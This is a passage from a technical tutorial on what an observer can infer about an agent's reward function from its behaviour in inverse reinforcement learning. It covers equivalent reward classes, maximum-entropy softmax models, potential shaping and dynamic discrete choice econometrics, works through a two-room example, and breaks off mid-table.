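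For the remaining cases, suppose every state offers the same two actions, with the same results. The agent's later options are then the same wherever it lands, so it simply picks the action with the higher expected reward in the next state. There are three ways in which the standard forms can differ:

- Some state $s$ is among the worst under $R$ but not under $R'$. Let one action lead to $s$ and the other to a state $t$ that is worst under $R'$. Under $R'$, always going to $s$ is the only optimal policy. Under $R$, going to $s$ can be optimal only if $t$ is equally bad, and then every policy is optimal.
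- Some state is among the best under one reward but not under the other. The same construction works with best states in place of worst ones.
- The best and worst states agree, but some state $s$ has a lower value under $R$ than under $R'$. Choose a probability $p$ between the two values. One action leads to $s$ for certain, and the other leads to a best state with probability $p$ and to a worst state otherwise. The gamble has an expected reward of $p$ under both standard forms, so the agent with reward $R$ gambles and the agent with reward $R'$ goes to $s$.

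In an example of the last case, two people have rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 3.4, 4) for the same four states. In standard form, the third state is worth about 0.67 to the first person and 0.8 to the second. If they can have either the third state or a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of the fourth state and a 25 per cent chance of the first, the first person chooses the gamble and the second person chooses the third state.

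These constructions work at any discount factor above 0, so changing the transition probabilities is enough to separate the classes, provided that rewards are assigned to states. If rewards are assigned to transitions, changing the transition probabilities cannot reveal potential shaping, as the jamming door example showed. To detect it, the observer also has to see the person act under a different discount factor.

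### Ratios of what

Amin and Singh's example of two equivalent rewards is (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 turns the first into the second. The ratio of the second reward to the first is 2 in one version, and in the other it would require dividing 1/3 by 0. A ratio of reward differences avoids this problem because the constant $c$ cancels in each difference and the factor $\alpha$ cancels in the division:

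$$\frac{(\alpha x+c)-(\alpha y+c)}{(\alpha z+c)-(\alpha y+c)}=\frac{x-y}{z-y}.$$

The table compares several rewards for the same four states with the first row.

| Rewards | Second ÷ first | (Third − first) ÷ (fourth − first) | Same preferences as the first row? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3, 4) | 2 | 2/3 | – |
| (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) | undefined | 2/3 | Yes |
| (101, 102, 103, 104) | about 1.01 | 2/3 | Yes |
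| (1, 2, 3.4, 4) | 2 | 0.8 | No |
| (4, 3, 2, 1) | 0.75 | 2/3 | No |

Behaviour can reveal both the ratios of reward differences and which end of the scale is good, so the slogan "only ratios can be identified" is incomplete. Reversing the order of the rewards, as in the last row, leaves every ratio of differences unchanged because both gaps change sign. Someone who knew only the ratios could not tell a person who loves the fourth state from one who hates it, but their behaviour would easily reveal the difference.

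With $d$ states there are $d-2$ independent ratios, since the worst and best states only mark the ends of the scale. If rewards depend only on the room, the two rooms therefore have no ratio to measure. Once an observer knows that the person prefers B to A, optimal behaviour in endless tasks can reveal nothing more about those two rewards.

### Measuring a ratio with one gamble

A third room gives the observer something to measure. Suppose the reward per step is 0 in room A, 1 in room B and 0.4 in room C, with a discount factor of 0.9. The person is in C and can either stay there forever or go through a door that leads to B with probability $p$ and to A otherwise. Nobody can leave A or B. Amin and Singh use this arrangement, making the best and worst states permanent.

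Staying in C is worth $0.4 \times 10 = 4$. Taking the door gives 0.4 for the current step and then, on average, $0.9 \times 10p$. At $p = 0.5$ the door is worth 4.9, so the person takes it. At $p = 0.3$ it is worth 3.1, so the person stays. The two options are equal at $p = 0.4$, the standard-form reward of room C. In general, the person is indifferent when

$$p^*=\frac{R(C)-R(A)}{R(B)-R(A)}.$$

The indifference probability is thus a ratio of reward differences. The discount factor cancels because both options begin with the same step in C and then stay in one place forever. Changing the rewards to 20 in A, 70 in B and 40 in C leaves the probability at 0.4.

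One observed choice shows only which side of $p$ the ratio lies on. A person who takes the door at 0.5 has a ratio of at most 0.5, and an observer needs to see choices at other probabilities to narrow it down.

This formula also holds only if the outcomes are permanent. If a person who landed in A could walk on to B, landing in A would be worth 9 and landing in B 10. Taking the door would then be worth at least 8.5 for any $p$, and the person would always take it. The observer would learn only that C is worth less than 0.9 on this scale.

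### The link to von Neumann and Morgenstern

Economists faced the same problem with utility. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, describes how, early in the twentieth century, ordinalists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that utilities had any numerical meaning. A person who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk might have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 0 and −8. Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than this order. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

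Their method gives two outcomes the utilities 0 and 1 and looks for a lottery between them that the person finds exactly as good as a third outcome. The first two outcomes need not be the worst and the best. If the person is indifferent between the outcome at 1 and an even chance of the outcome at 0 or a better outcome, the better outcome has utility 2. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfying certain axioms determine a utility function except for its unit and zero. The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales also differ only in their unit and zero. A change from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is a change from 50 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so doubling the temperature in Celsius does not double it in Fahrenheit. But if one rise in temperature is twice as large as another in Celsius, it is also twice as large in Fahrenheit.

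Amin and Singh's gamble is this method built into an environment. A person who satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility. An observer who models a person as maximising expected discounted reward has already assumed this, but real people may not behave this way. For example, someone might prefer B to C and C to A, yet refuse to leave C for a gamble between B and A, however small the chance of A. No finite rewards can represent these preferences.

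The method also requires the person to know the probabilities. If they overestimate the chance that the door leads to B by 10 percentage points, they will be indifferent when the true probability is 0.3, and the observer will record the wrong ratio.

Preferences between lotteries over whole futures leave more ambiguity about the reward than the rooms example suggests. Skalse and colleagues considered an observer who knows a person's preferences between all lotteries over the possible paths from the starting states. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, these preferences determine the ratios of differences between the paths' total discounted rewards. But shaping can still move reward between the steps along a path, provided every starting state has the same potential. This condition holds if the person always starts in A, so A's potential of 5 leaves every preference between lotteries unchanged.

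### What fixes the zero

The theorem assumes that tasks never end. If a person can end the task, it matters whether rewards are above or below zero. In the earlier example of the agent hurrying to its goal, the agent does best to finish if each step earns −1 and to carry on if each step earns +1.

If the task can end, choices can also reveal ratios of raw rewards. Suppose one room gives a reward of 1 per step and another gives 2. A door in the first room leads permanently to the better room with probability $p$ and otherwise ends the task. A person in the first room is indifferent between staying and taking the door at $p = 1/2$, the ratio of the two rewards. If the rewards were 101 and 102, the person would be indifferent only at about 0.99, because ending the task would mean losing almost as much as the better room could give. The ratio of raw rewards is still a ratio of reward differences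 if ending the task counts as a third state with a reward of 0, since each room's reward is then its difference from that state's reward.

Even without an explicit choice to quit, adding a constant to every reward can change behaviour if different plans take different numbers of steps. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of travel behaviour, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) note that adding a constant is harmless only if the number of steps is fixed or otherwise controlled. For example, suppose a traveller who doesn't discount future rewards can take a route of three roads with a reward of −2 each or a route of five roads with a reward of −1 each. The totals are −6 and −5, so the traveller takes the five-road route. Subtracting 1 from the reward of every road changes the totals to −9 and −10, and the traveller switches to the three-road route.

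The observer still has to know what the exit is worth to the person. Setting it to zero assumes that whatever happens after the task has no net value to them. Someone who leaves a room for good may dislike the room or may have dinner waiting at home, so the choice to leave shows only that they prefer whatever comes next to staying.

### What fixes the scale

The unit of reward becomes meaningful when the observer can add a reward of known size. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a person who maximises the sum of a private reward, which is the same in every task, and a known reward specific to each task. In their driving example, the private reward covers courtesy towards pedestrians and other vehicles, while the task may reward successful parallel parking.

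In this setting, two private rewards lead to the same optimal policies in every task if and only if they differ by a constant. To separate two rewards whose difference is not constant, Amin and colleagues choose a task reward that cancels one of them. A person with the cancelled reward is then indifferent between all states, while someone with the other reward still prefers some states to others.

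In the two-room example, suppose one person's rewards for A and B are 0 and 1 and another's are 0 and 3. In Amin and Singh's original setting, no environment can distinguish these two people by their choices. Now add a known reward of 2 for each step in A. The first person goes to A, which is worth 2 per step against 1 in B, while the second goes to B, which is worth 3 against 2. The ambiguity about scale was representational in the original setting, but is experimental here. Whether an ambiguity is representational or experimental therefore depends on which changes to a task the observer can make.

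The person must value the added reward at the stated rate. If the observer pays 2 coins per step but doesn't know how much the person values a coin, the observer learns only how the gap between the rooms compares with the value of 2 coins, and the scale of the person's rewards remains unknown. That comparison is enough for many purposes. Transport planners, for example, use travellers' choices to estimate how much money travellers think an hour of travel time is worth. Tran and colleagues caution that such an estimate also depends on separating preferences from circumstances, since a person who seems to like staying at home may have a child to look after.

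An observer can also use the randomness in a person's choices to measure how much better one option is than another. This doesn't work for a perfectly optimal agent, whose choices have no such randomness. In a common model, the odds of choosing the better of two options are $e^{g/\tau}$, where $g$ is the gap in value between them and the temperature $\tau$ is the amount of randomness. A gap of 2 at a temperature of 1 gives odds of about 7.4 to 1, so the person picks the better option 88 per cent of the time. A gap of 20 at a temperature of 10 gives the same figure. The data therefore determine only the gap divided by the temperature, and the observer has to know the temperature to recover the gap itself. Tran and colleagues describe the general rule that an observer cannot detect a change in the scale of the reward if the scale of the noise changes with it.

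Behaviour can reveal more than ratios when the observer has both a zero and a unit for reward. Skalse and colleagues show this for a person who compares short pieces of behaviour, including doing nothing at all, with a known amount of noise in the answers. If the temperature, which measures the noise, is 1 and the person prefers one step in a room to nothing 73 per cent of the time, the odds are about $e$ to 1 and the reward of that step is 1. Doing nothing supplies the zero and the noise supplies the unit, so the observer can recover the reward of every possible transition exactly. The noise makes the answers more informative, because noiseless answers to the same questions would reveal only the order of the options.

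### One environment rarely reveals even the ratios

An observer who sees only one environment usually cannot measure the ratios. In the earlier corridor, the agent's walk to x was optimal for any reward at y from −9 to 1. With rewards of 0 at the start and 1 at x, the ratio that compares y with the other two squares can take any value in that range.

When rewards belong to actions, shaping removes even more. In the two rooms, the potential of 5 in A changed the reward for leaving A from 0 to −5 and the reward for leaving B from 0 to 4.5, while staying in B still earned 1. One ratio compares leaving B with the two actions on which the optimal policy relies:

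$$\frac{r(B,\text{leave})-r(A,\text{leave})}{r(B,\text{stay})-r(A,\text{leave})}.$$

The ratio is 0 for the original rewards and $9.5/6$, or about 1.58, for the shaped ones. Both sets of rewards produce the same policy, so the observer cannot tell which ratio is right.

Random choices reduce this ambiguity but do not remove it. As *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, the probability of each action depends only on how its value compares with those of the other actions in the same state. Any change to the reward that raises all the values in a state equally therefore leaves the choices there unchanged, and potential shaping is such a change. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) therefore concludes that behaviour in one environment determines the reward only up to a potential for each state, even when the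 temperature is known. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to tasks with infinitely many states and actions, where the reward may also vary on any set of state-action pairs that the agent has zero probability of encountering.

Random choices reveal the ratios between losses from mistakes. In the two rooms, staying in A once loses 0.9 and leaving B once loses 1.9, with or without the potential. If the person's odds of making each mistake depend on its loss divided by an unknown temperature, an observer can work out that the first loss is about 47 per cent of the second. But each loss combines the rewards of several steps, so the observer still can't tell whether the person enjoys walking out of B.

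## Maximum-entropy models: what random choices add

Comparing the losses from two mistakes required assuming that people make mistakes with larger losses less often than mistakes with smaller ones. Maximum-entropy models make this assumption exact. The agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, so it takes every action with some probability and takes better actions more often. Its choices rule out many more reward functions than a perfect agent's do, and those that still fit differ only by potential shaping.

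### A bonus for randomness

The bonus is based on entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its probability over the available actions. If $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, the entropy in that state is

$$H(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log \pi(a|s),$$

with natural logarithms. Entropy is zero when one action is certain. With two actions, it is 0.33 for a 90:10 split and reaches its maximum of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, for an even split. The agent chooses its policy to maximise

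$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl[r(s_t,a_t)+\tau H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\bigr],$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature, the weight of the bonus. At temperature 1, a person who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to leave room A gets 0.69 for that step on top of the reward.

Cao and colleagues explain that without the bonus, an optimal agent typically uses one action per state, and a tiny change in the reward can make it switch abruptly to another. The bonus makes the action probabilities change smoothly with the reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* gives an empirical reason for the model: people sometimes take inferior actions, which a model of perfect choice rules out.

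### How the bonus leads to the softmax rule

Let $V(s)$ be the most the agent can expect from state $s$ onward, bonuses included. The Q-value of an action is again its reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_a(s,s')V(s').$$

In each state, the agent looks for the probabilities $p_a$ that maximise

$$\sum_a p_a Q(s,a)-\tau\sum_a p_a\log p_a.$$

At the best choice, the agent cannot gain by moving a sliver of probability from one action to another. Extra probability on action $a$ raises the total at the rate $Q(s,a)-\tau\log p_a-\tau$, so this rate must be the same for every action. It follows that $\tau\log p_a$ equals $Q(s,a)$ minus a number common to all the actions in the state. Since the probabilities add up to 1,

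$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{b}e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}.$$

This is the softmax rule. No action has probability zero, because the rate of gain from the first sliver of probability would be infinite. Putting the best probabilities back into the total gives the value of the state and a shorter form of the rule:

$$V(s)=\tau\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\tau},\qquad \pi(a|s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\tau}.$$

The Q-values and $V$ depend on each other, so we have to solve for them together. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that there is exactly one solution. From any starting guess, each recomputation of the values multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor.

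As the temperature falls towards zero, the agent takes the best action almost always. As it rises, the choices approach an even split.

### The two rooms at temperature 1

In the running example, staying in B earns 1, every other action earns 0 and the discount factor is 0.9. At temperature 1, the two values solve

$$V(A)=\log\bigl(e^{0.9V(A)}+e^{0.9V(B)}\bigr),\qquad V(B)=\log\bigl(e^{1+0.9V(B)}+e^{0.9V(A)}\bigr),$$

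which gives $V(A)\approx 10.94$ and $V(B)\approx 11.70$. The Q-values and probabilities follow.

| Action | Q-value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 9.84 | 0.335 |
| Leave A | 10.53 | 0.665 |
| Stay in B | 11.53 | 0.844 |
| Leave B | 9.84 | 0.156 |

The value of B is now 11.70, which is more than the total of 10 for staying there forever because it includes the bonuses for randomness. About 7.02 of it is reward and 4.68 is bonus. By wandering, the person collects nearly 3 fewer units of reward than they would by staying.

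### What the frequencies reveal

Dividing the softmax probabilities of two actions in the same state cancels everything they have in common. Taking logarithms then gives

$$\tau\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,b).$$

The left side contains the log-odds, which an observer can estimate by counting how often each action is chosen. The right side is the difference in long-run value between the two actions, so the observer can infer the size of that difference, in units of the temperature, from the same counts. Kang calls this step Hotz–Miller inversion, after the economists who introduced it in 1993.

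In room A, the odds of leaving are about 2 to 1, so leaving is worth 0.69 more than staying. In room B, the odds of staying are about 5.4 to 1, so staying is worth 1.69 more than leaving. The earlier comparison gave larger differences, 0.9 and 1.9, because it assumed that the person makes one mistake and then follows the best policy. A person who will sometimes leave B again gains less by reaching it.

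The five people in the first two-room table had different rewards that all fitted the policy of leaving A and staying in B. At temperature 1 their choices differ:

| Possible person | Leaves A | Stays in B |
|---|---|---|
| Likes only staying in B (the original) | 67% | 84% |
| Likes A almost as much | 36% | 77% |
| Likes the act of leaving B even more than staying | 74% | 63% |
| Dislikes A and cares nothing for B | 71% | 71% |
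| Does not care about anything | 50% | 50% |

An observer who knows the temperature and sees 67 and 84 per cent can rule out the other four. The second person also shows that the most frequent action isn't always the one a perfect agent would take. With a reward of 0.8 for staying in A, a perfect agent would leave for B and stay there. But this person would soon wander out of B, so the unrewarded step of walking there usually isn't worth taking.

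If we assume only that the agent acts optimally, the constant reward in the last row fits every policy in every environment. In a maximum-entropy model, it makes all the Q-values in a state equal, so it fits only a policy that chooses each action with equal probability. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues make this point in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), objecting that papers in the field often cite the constant reward to show that the problem is hopeless.

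The even split depends on how the observer lists the actions. Suppose the person cares about nothing, and B has a chair and a sofa, so there are two ways of staying there. The person then leaves A 60 per cent of the time, because B offers more scope for randomness. An observer who counts sitting in the chair and sitting on the sofa as one action would infer a reward of $\log 2$, or 0.69, for staying in B. This reward comes entirely from merging the two actions.

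Rare actions also make the log-odds hard to measure. If a person takes an action once in a thousand visits on average, an observer who watches a thousand visits has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing it. The estimated probability is then zero, and no finite reward fits it. Measuring the log-odds therefore takes far more data than finding out which action the person prefers.

### Exactly one reward for each value function

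The long-run differences do not determine the rewards, because a high Q-value can come from the action itself or from where it leads. Cao and colleagues describe exactly what remains open. Take any policy $\bar\pi$ that gives every action a positive probability, and choose any number $v(s)$ for each state. Their theorem states that exactly one reward function has $\bar\pi$ as its maximum-entropy policy and $v$ as its value function:

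$$r(s,a)=\tau\log\bar\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P_a(s,s')v(s').$$

There can be at most one such reward, because the softmax rule in its short form, $\bar\pi(a|s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-v(s))/\tau}$, rearranges to this formula. It remains to show that the reward really has the chosen $v$ as its value function. Let $V$ be its actual value function and let $g(s)=(V(s)-v(s))/\tau$ measure the discrepancy. Substituting the reward into the equation for $V$ gives

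$$e^{g(s)}=\sum_a\bar\pi(a|s)\exp\Bigl(\gamma\sum_{s'}P_a(s,s')g(s')\Bigr).$$

The right side is a weighted average of numbers between $e^{\gamma\min g}$ and $e^{\gamma\max g}$. Applying this at the states where $g$ is lowest and highest gives $\min g\ge\gamma\min g$ and $\max g\le\gamma\max g$. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, the lowest discrepancy cannot be negative and the highest cannot be positive. The discrepancy is therefore zero everywhere, and the softmax rule returns the policy $\bar\pi$.

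Since $v$ can be anything, the policy contains no information about the value function. An observer who learned the value of every state from another source could calculate every reward.

### Only shaping remains

Suppose two rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ fit the same policy, with value functions $v_1$ and $v_2$. Subtracting one formula from the other cancels the term with the policy:

$$r_2(s,a)-r_1(s,a)=\gamma\sum_{s'}P_a(s,s')\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),\qquad \Phi=v_1-v_2.$$

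This is potential shaping, with the potential of the next state averaged over the environment's transition probabilities. As we saw, shaping doesn't change the agent's choice probabilities, so two rewards on state-action pairs fit the same policy if and only if they differ by shaping of this kind. Shaping is therefore the only source of ambiguity for a maximum-entropy agent with a known temperature, whereas most of the ambiguity for a perfect agent had other sources.

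With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the observer learns $k-1$ independent numbers per state, or $n(k-1)$ in all. That leaves $nk-n(k-1)=n$ free numbers, one value per state. One of these degrees of freedom only moves the zero point of the rewards, since adding a constant to every value adds a constant to every reward.

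In the earlier environment with 100 states and 5 actions, the observer now measures the 400 differences in value and remains ignorant of the 100 state values. In the two rooms, two measurements leave two of the four unknowns free, and every reward that fits has the form

$$\begin{aligned}
r(A,\text{stay})&=-1.09+0.1\,v(A), & r(A,\text{leave})&=-0.41+v(A)-0.9\,v(B),\\
r(B,\text{stay})&=-0.17+0.1\,v(B), & r(B,\text{leave})&=-1.86+v(B)-0.9\,v(A).
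\end{aligned}$$

The constants are the logarithms of the four probabilities. A perfect agent's rewards filled a four-dimensional wedge, while these rewards lie on a two-dimensional plane. The plane has no edges, and it still contains very different people:

| Person | Stay in A | Leave A | Stay in B | Leave B | $v(A)$ | $v(B)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10.94 | 11.70 |
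| Both values set to zero | −1.09 | −0.41 | −0.17 | −1.86 | 0 | 0 |
| The original with potential 5 in A | −0.5 | −5 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.94 | 11.70 |
| The original with potential 10 in B | 0 | 9 | 0 | −10 | 10.94 | 1.70 |

All four people leave A about 67 per cent of the time and stay in B about 84 per cent of the time. The first enjoys being in B. The second dislikes every action but dislikes staying in B the least. The fourth gets nothing from being in either room, but loves walking into B and hates walking out.

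Cao and colleagues ran the same test on a larger problem with 10 states, 5 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a temperature of 1. They drew a reward at random, computed its policy and gave a fitting procedure the exact policy and transition probabilities. The procedure searched for a matching reward from six random starting points and reproduced the action probabilities with errors on the order of one in ten thousand, but it failed to recover the true reward. Sampling error cannot explain the failure, because the procedure had the exact policy. The policy provided only 40 independent measurements for 50 unknown rewards, which left 10 degrees of freedom undetermined.

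Setting every value to zero makes the reward of each action equal to the temperature times the logarithm of its probability. Although this easily calculated reward probably isn't the true one, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows that it gives correct differences between the values of policies in the same environment. For example, starting from A, going to B and staying there yields 9 more units of the original reward than remaining in A. Under the logarithmic reward, the two plans are worth −1.94 and −10.94, which also differ by 9. The difference is unchanged because the new reward lowers both values by 10.94, the original value of A. With other transition probabilities or another discount factor, the reduction would generally differ between plans.

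### The same model in econometrics

Economists derived the softmax rule without a bonus for randomness. In a dynamic discrete choice model, each action has an ordinary reward, which depends on the state, and an extra reward that changes at random from one step to the next. The person sees all the extra rewards before choosing and takes the action with the highest total, but the observer sees only the choice.

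The usual model draws the extra rewards independently from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities. If we add these draws to the Q-values, the probability that an action has the highest total is exactly its softmax probability. The expected highest total is $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ plus a constant, which is zero if the draws average zero. Kang uses these two facts to prove that the econometric model and the maximum-entropy model have the same equations, and so the same Q-values and policy. The spread of the draws corresponds to the temperature. If the draws don't average zero, every Q-value shifts by the same constant and the choices stay the same.

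In the econometric model, a person leaves room B for a reason the observer can't see, such as a phone call in the next room. In the maximum-entropy model, the person acts at random because randomness itself counts towards the objective. The observer can't distinguish these explanations from any record of states and actions. Both models also assume that the randomness at each step is independent of the randomness at the next. If an illness keeps a person in A for a week, this assumption fails, and the observer may mistake the illness for a liking for A.

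Economists also had the identification result first. In Kang's restatement, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) proved that two rewards with the same choice probabilities, transition probabilities and discount factor differ only by a potential for each state. Cao and colleagues published the corresponding theorem for maximum-entropy agents in 2021. Kang says the two fields studied the same probabilistic model under different names.

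The extended theorem in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents with infinitely many actions, such as a driver who can turn the wheel to any angle, in tasks with a fixed number of steps. It replaces the probability of each action with a probability density and the sum in the softmax rule with an integral. The researcher must first choose a reference measure, which sets how much weight each range of actions carries when the reward is constant. Measuring steering by the angle of the wheel or by the curvature of the path can give different reference measures, so a driver who is indifferent under one may seem to have preferences under the other. The same problem arises with finitely many actions, when the researcher must decide whether to count the chair and the sofa as one action or two.

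### A different model for whole paths

Another model with a similar name assigns probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. Ziebart and co-authors introduced it in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). In a common version, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, multiplied by the probabilities of the transitions along it:

$$\Pr(s_0,a_0,s_1,\dots)\;\propto\;\Pr(s_0)\prod_t e^{r(s_t,a_t)}P_{a_t}(s_t,s_{t+1}).$$

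If every action has only one possible outcome, the agent can follow any path it chooses. Kim and colleagues use the path formula for this case, with a fixed number of steps and an undiscounted entropy bonus, where it describes a maximum-entropy agent exactly. They prove that such an agent's behaviour from a single starting state determines the total reward of every possible path, up to one constant shared by all paths.

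The two models make different predictions when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent can accept 0 for certain or toss a fair coin for 2 or −2. At temperature 1, a maximum-entropy agent chooses each option half the time, because both are worth 0 on average. Under the path formula, the certain option has weight 1 and the coin has weight $0.5e^{2}+0.5e^{-2}\approx 3.76$, so the agent tosses the coin 79 per cent of the time. The formula implies that the agent wins 98 per cent of the tosses, which is impossible with a fair coin.

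Kim and colleagues call it a common misconception that the path formula always describes a maximum-entropy agent. In their counterexample, one state has a reward 10 higher than the rest, but the next state is completely random whatever the agent does, so the agent chooses every action with equal probability. The path formula instead makes a path with one extra visit to the high-reward state about 22,000 times more likely. An agent with a constant reward would also choose evenly, so an observer could not tell from the agent's choices whether it prefers the high-reward state.

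Cao and colleagues separately criticise many methods based on the path formula for tacitly treating the agent as short-sighted. If we interpret each factor $e^{r(s,a)}$ as the probability of an action, the reward must be the logarithm of that probability, and the value of future states does not enter. In the two rooms, this gives rewards of −1.09, −0.41, −0.17 and −1.86. These rewards reproduce the behaviour, but they attribute to each action the value of everything that follows it. The criticism applies to this interpretation of a fitted reward, not to every agent that obeys the path formula. When outcomes are certain, such an agent weighs the total reward of whole paths, so it does look ahead.

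### When the temperature is unknown

All of these results assume a known temperature, because choices reveal only the ratio of reward to temperature. A person who gets a reward of 1 for staying in B at temperature 1 acts just like one who gets 5 at temperature 5. Researchers often set the temperature to 1, so they measure rewards in units of the person's temperature.

If we instead keep the reward at 1, the temperature strongly affects the choices. The last two columns of this table give the difference in long-run value between the two actions in each room.

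| Temperature | Leaves A | Stays in B | Value difference in A | Value difference in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98.9% | 99.99% | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 67% | 84% | 0.69 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 52% | 57% | 0.49 | 1.49 |

Someone who almost never leaves B may strongly prefer it or may just be very consistent. An observer who assumes two people have the same temperature will mistake any difference in their consistency for a difference in the strength of their preferences.

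In the two-room example, not knowing the temperature raises the number of free quantities from two to three, but the observer still knows the ratio of the two value differences.

An observer who assumes the wrong temperature can still correctly predict the same behaviour in the same rooms. The error matters once someone adds a reward of known size. Suppose the person gets a reward of 5 for staying in B and chooses at temperature 5, while the observer assumes a temperature of 1 and so infers a reward of 1. If someone then offers the person 2 per step for staying in A, the observer predicts that the person will leave A 3 per cent of the time, but the person leaves 53 per cent of the time.

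## Assumptions that single out one reward in a single environment

Even when the observer knows the temperature, the person's choices in the two rooms leave one number per room undetermined. An observer who cannot watch the person anywhere else must make assumptions that fix those numbers to get a single reward function. Data can contradict only some of these assumptions, and a mistake about one action can distort the rewards inferred for all the others.

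### The widest margin

Ng and Russell's heuristic for a perfect agent prefers rewards that make mistakes costly. In each state, it takes the expected value of the next state under the observed action and subtracts the same quantity for the best alternative. It then maximises the sum of these margins minus a penalty for large rewards:

$$\max_R\;\sum_s\min_{a\neq\pi(s)}\bigl[(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\bigr](s)\;-\;\lambda\sum_s|R(s)|.$$

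The reward must belong to the feasible set. It must also stay within fixed bounds, because otherwise multiplying it by a large number would widen every margin. The penalty, with weight $\lambda$, favours sparse rewards, which are zero in most states.

The corridor from the maze example, where the agent walks through y to x and stays there, shows how much depends on $\lambda$. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the margins add up to $2.9R(x)-1.9R(y)-R(\text{start})$. The best reward for each penalty is then:

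| Penalty weight | Start | y | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Between 1 and 1.9 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Between 1.9 and 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a weight of 1.5, the inferred reward at y is as negative as the one at x is positive. At a weight of 2, the inferred reward at y is zero. No weight produces a higher reward at y than at the start, although a reward of 0.5 at y also fits the walk.

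*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) relates the margin to opportunity cost, the value of the best option a person gives up. But the economic principle concerns how people choose given their preferences. It gives no reason to expect preferences that make mistakes much worse than the best option.

### Prior probabilities

A Bayesian observer, as in Ramachandran and Amir's method, starts with a prior probability for each reward function and updates it on the data $D$. For two reward functions, Bayes' rule gives

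$$\frac{\Pr(r_1\mid D)}{\Pr(r_2\mid D)}=\frac{\Pr(D\mid r_1)}{\Pr(D\mid r_2)}\times\frac{\Pr(r_1)}{\Pr(r_2)}.$$

If both rewards produce the same policy, every possible record of behaviour is equally likely under both. Kang uses this fact to show that no estimator can tell the two rewards apart. Here, the equal likelihoods make the first factor on the right exactly 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds however much data we collect.

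Suppose the observer initially thinks the original person, who likes only staying in B, is 20 times as probable as the person with potential 5 in A, who loves walking out of B. After a million observed steps, the odds are still 20 to 1, because the two behave identically. Observation can still rule against people who behave differently. The person who likes A almost as much as B leaves A only 36 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the original. If the observer sees a hundred visits to A, with departures at the original's rate, the odds in the original's favour grow by a factor of more than 100 million.

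The prior alone therefore determines which of the reward functions that fit is most probable. Suppose it treats the four reward values as independent draws from the same bell curve centered on zero. The most probable reward function is the one closest to zero among those that fit: −0.25 for staying in A, −0.22 for leaving A, 0.75 for staying in B and −0.28 for leaving B. These values are close to the original ones with 0.25 subtracted from each. But the observer would infer the same values even if the person actually got a high reward from leaving B.

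### An action with a known reward

Economists usually pick one action in each state, called the anchor action, and assume they know its reward. In John Rust's 1987 model of bus maintenance, as Kang describes it, the anchor action is replacing the engine, and the model includes the cost of a new engine.

Knowing one reward per state is enough because each value function goes with exactly one reward. Call the anchor action $a_s$ and its known reward $g(s)$. Substituting them into the formula that links rewards and value functions gives

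$$v(s)=g(s)-\tau\log\pi(a_s|s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_{a_s}(s,s')\,v(s').$$

Only $v$ is unknown. The equation has the same form as the one for the value of a fixed policy, so it has exactly one solution. That solution is the value of always taking the anchor action and earning $g(s)-\tau\log\pi(a_s|s)$ at each step. For a given $g$, a state's value is higher when the anchor action is chosen rarely there, because the other actions must be worth more.

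In the two rooms, let the anchor be moving to the other room, with reward 0. At temperature 1, the original person's choices give

$$v(A)=0.408+0.9\,v(B),\qquad v(B)=1.856+0.9\,v(A),$$

so $v(A)\approx10.94$ and $v(B)\approx11.70$. The reward for staying is the logarithm of its probability plus a tenth of the room's value. That comes to $-1.094+1.094=0$ in A and $-0.170+1.170=1$ in B, which are the true rewards.

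The method works here because moving really does earn 0. Now suppose that leaving B costs the person 1, while the other rewards stay the same. This person leaves A 64 per cent of the time and stays in B 93 per cent of the time. An observer who still sets both moves to 0 gets the following:

| Action | True reward | Recovered reward |
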